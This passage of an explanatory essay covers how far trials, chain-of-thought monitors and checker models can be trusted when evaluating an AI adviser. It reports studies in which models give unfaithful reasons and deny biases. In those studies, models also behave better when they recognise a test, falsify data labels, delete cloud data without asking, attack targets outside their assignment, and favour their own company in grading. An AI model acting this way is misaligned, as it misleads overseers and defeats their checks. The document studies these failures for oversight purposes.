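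Hint tests have become less informative because recent models often ignore the hints. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model's own preferences influence its answers. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet and promised money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers set the threshold at the model's median answer without the bet and varied which side helped the good cause, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good cause's side half the time.

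Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Gemini often admitted in its reasoning that it had taken the donation into account. The Claude models often denied it. In one case, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure in steps down to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest. (Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.)

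Nobody could have proved the bias from that one answer, since an honest estimator also revises its figures. The bias shows up only across many pairs of questions that differ in a detail that should not matter. The managers could test their adviser in the same way, by giving it the launch brief many times, changing only which company would supply the service for C, and checking whether its recommendation changes.

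Unfaithful reasons weaken the case for judging the reasoning, but less for overseers who use the stated reasons only to judge the plan than for those who use them to judge the adviser. The adviser's motive doesn't change whether its claims about where customers live are true or whether its argument is sound, so the managers can still check both. But an adviser that favours one supplier may leave out the arguments against C, and the managers can't check an argument they never see. Unfaithful reasons are also a poor guide to what the adviser will recommend next time.

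### How useful the reasoning still is

A model's written reasoning can be worth reading even when it leaves things out. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured whether people could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both measures when working on hard problems. Their written reasoning was therefore enough to support their answers, but it may not have included everything that influenced those answers. The researchers also warn that their method does not replace tests on models that are trying to hide something.

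OpenAI measured how much a model's chain of thought helps a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first model did, such as whether a change in the task influenced the first model's answer. Monitors given the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers.

The advantage has shrunk, however. At most lengths, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it also tended to be shorter. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long. It did not close in two others. In one of those, which concerned patients' opinions in health questions, changing the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it gave seemed unrelated to the change. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited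 what had influenced them. OpenAI wrote that if the overall decline continued in future models, it would probably soon have much less confidence that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Behaviour during a test

The formula for a policy's value assumes that the policy gives each action the same probability whenever the same situation comes up. A system that can tell when people are testing it may not do this.

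Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI systems at work came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider unprompted that they might be in one or act on it.

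Evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, in different directions for different models. It also cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested from the reasoning had little effect on the answers. Such remarks are also an incomplete guide to whether a model is aware of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in their internal activity. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always put such awareness into words.

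*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same opening sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. An overseer who relied on the runs with that sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The study was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

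To see the formal consequence, let π(a | x, test) be the probability that the system takes action a when it believes people are testing it, and π(a | x, use) the probability when it believes the work is real. A trial that the system recognises estimates

Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x, test) · r(x, a)

but the firm needs the same sum with π(a | x, use). The product and the market may be identical, yet the trial and the real launch are now different situations, and the trial contains no cases of the second. Coverage has failed. Reweighting the results can't repair this, because the managers would need to know how the system acts when it believes the work is real, which is what they were trying to find out.

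If the system recognises only some trials as tests, the rest are still evidence of how it behaves in real use, but there is less of it. After 3,000 trial uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the system took nine in ten of those uses for tests, only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the bound for real use rises to 1%.

This weakens the case for trials most, since their results were supposed to be on-policy. It also affects off-policy evaluation, because the managers planned to learn the adviser's choices by giving it the old briefs. An adviser that recognises an old brief might choose differently than it would for a live launch, so the managers would be estimating the value of a policy it never follows in practice.

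OpenAI did something similar with 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. It kept the earlier part of each conversation, let GPT-6 Astra produce the last turn, and simulated the results of its actions. Another model, given pairs of real and simulated records, mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. The figure would be 50% if the simulations were perfectly realistic. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

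In separate tests designed to provoke misconduct, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

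A test can also make a system look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulated security exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the setting was simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence that it would do the same in real use.

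Even large amounts of internal data may not show how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's auditors linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of their records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An overseer would need to know both to correct the results of a trial.

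### Equal averages and rare disasters

Suppose the managers have solved all these problems and know the exact average result of two advisers. The first earns $50,000 on every launch. The second earns $60,000 on 999 of every 1,000 launches and loses $9.94 million on the other. Both have a value of $50,000, but the second could ruin the firm.

In practice the second may look better. A record of 1,000 of its launches has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, and the managers would then estimate its value at $60,000. With an effective sample size of 100, like the one for "always B", that chance rises to about 90%. The managers could instead estimate the probability of a large loss, by scoring each case 1 if it led to one and 0 otherwise. This is the right quantity to estimate, but a record without disasters still contains little information about it.

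A small test can miss rare misbehaviour. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

OpenAI's replay of its staff's tasks was larger still, at 54,218 tasks. Its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no cases in the most severe category, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n rule, finding no cases in that many tasks is compatible with a rate of about one in 18,000. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar tasks a day would have about 55 cases a day. The real rate may be far lower, but there are too few tasks to establish that, and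 the calculation assumes that the monitor would have recognised every case.

Past records and trials both have this problem, but someone who understands a plan may see how it could go badly wrong without waiting for it to happen. The managers don't need 1,000 launches to realise that a contract with unlimited liability could bankrupt the firm.

### Better measures and different checks

A firm that doubts its three-month figures can follow up a random sample of the adviser's launches for a year, compare the results with those figures, and subtract the average difference from its estimate. The sample has to come from the adviser's own launches. In the discount example, following up the managers' launches would reveal an error of only two points, although the adviser's figures are 32 points too high.

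Overseers can also combine checks that fail for different reasons. Suppose a trial misses 10% of bad plans and a review of the adviser's reasons also misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of bad plans pass both checks. But if both checks rely on the three-month sales figures, they may miss the same plans, and as many as 10% could pass.

Using another AI model as a checker does not guarantee independence. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade texts that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to texts labelled as coming from an old Claude model than to those labelled as coming from an old OpenAI model. OpenAI's Codex favoured the OpenAI label on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A firm would therefore do better to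 hide which model wrote a plan, or to use checkers from more than one company.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues for examining a model's internals as well as its behaviour. A more capable model can be better at acting well during a test, but it is less clear that it can be better at not thinking about the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If this worked reliably for ordinary models, a trial could again provide evidence about real use. But Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had created the difference in behaviour themselves, and outside evaluators often have no access to a model's internals.

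### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another reply is to ask for predictions from a system that has nothing to gain from them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, which the research organisation LawZero is developing. The Predictor would give the probability that a statement such as "this launch will make a loss within two years" is true.

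The design tries to keep false claims and bad incentives from distorting these probabilities. The training data separate facts from claims, so a company's boast about its product enters as "the company claimed this", and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. It learns only to explain a fixed set of data, whereas an adviser that learns from sales has a reason to make its plans look good. MONA also keeps later results out of training, but it rewards actions that an overseer approves of, which leaves the system an incentive to please the overseer.

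When someone wants to act on a prediction, a separate guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the risk of specified harms. The guardrail withholds the prediction if giving it would raise that risk too much. A Predictor is dangerous if it would underestimate harm so consistently that the guardrail would let a disaster through.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

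The definition of R groups all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, with each Predictor weighted by its chance of arising at random before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

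Rarity alone is no protection against dangerous predictors. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random ones, but training finds them because it rewards accuracy. The grouping therefore compares dangerous predictors with harmless ones that fit the objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training directly favours the dangerous ones, because the harm they consider requires many coordinated errors and no training signal pushes towards it.

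The inequality is proved, but the claim that C and R are small is supported only by argument, and nobody has measured either for a real system. The wider safety argument, though not the proof, also requires that nobody chose the data or the Predictor's starting beliefs to steer it towards harm. The paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't supply a finished method. It doesn't cover misuse, attempts to manipulate the Predictor through its inputs, or the safety of larger systems that people might build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a Predictor might hold information that it can't express in words.

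Such a Predictor would give the firm one less reason to distrust a forecast, since it would have no preferred supplier and nothing to gain from approval. It could also forecast what the firm actually cares about, such as whether customers will still be buying in two years, instead of three-month sales. But the proof compares the Predictor with the best conclusion its data support, not with the truth. If the data contain nothing useful about C, an honest Predictor should report that it is very unsure, and the managers would still have to decide whether to try C.
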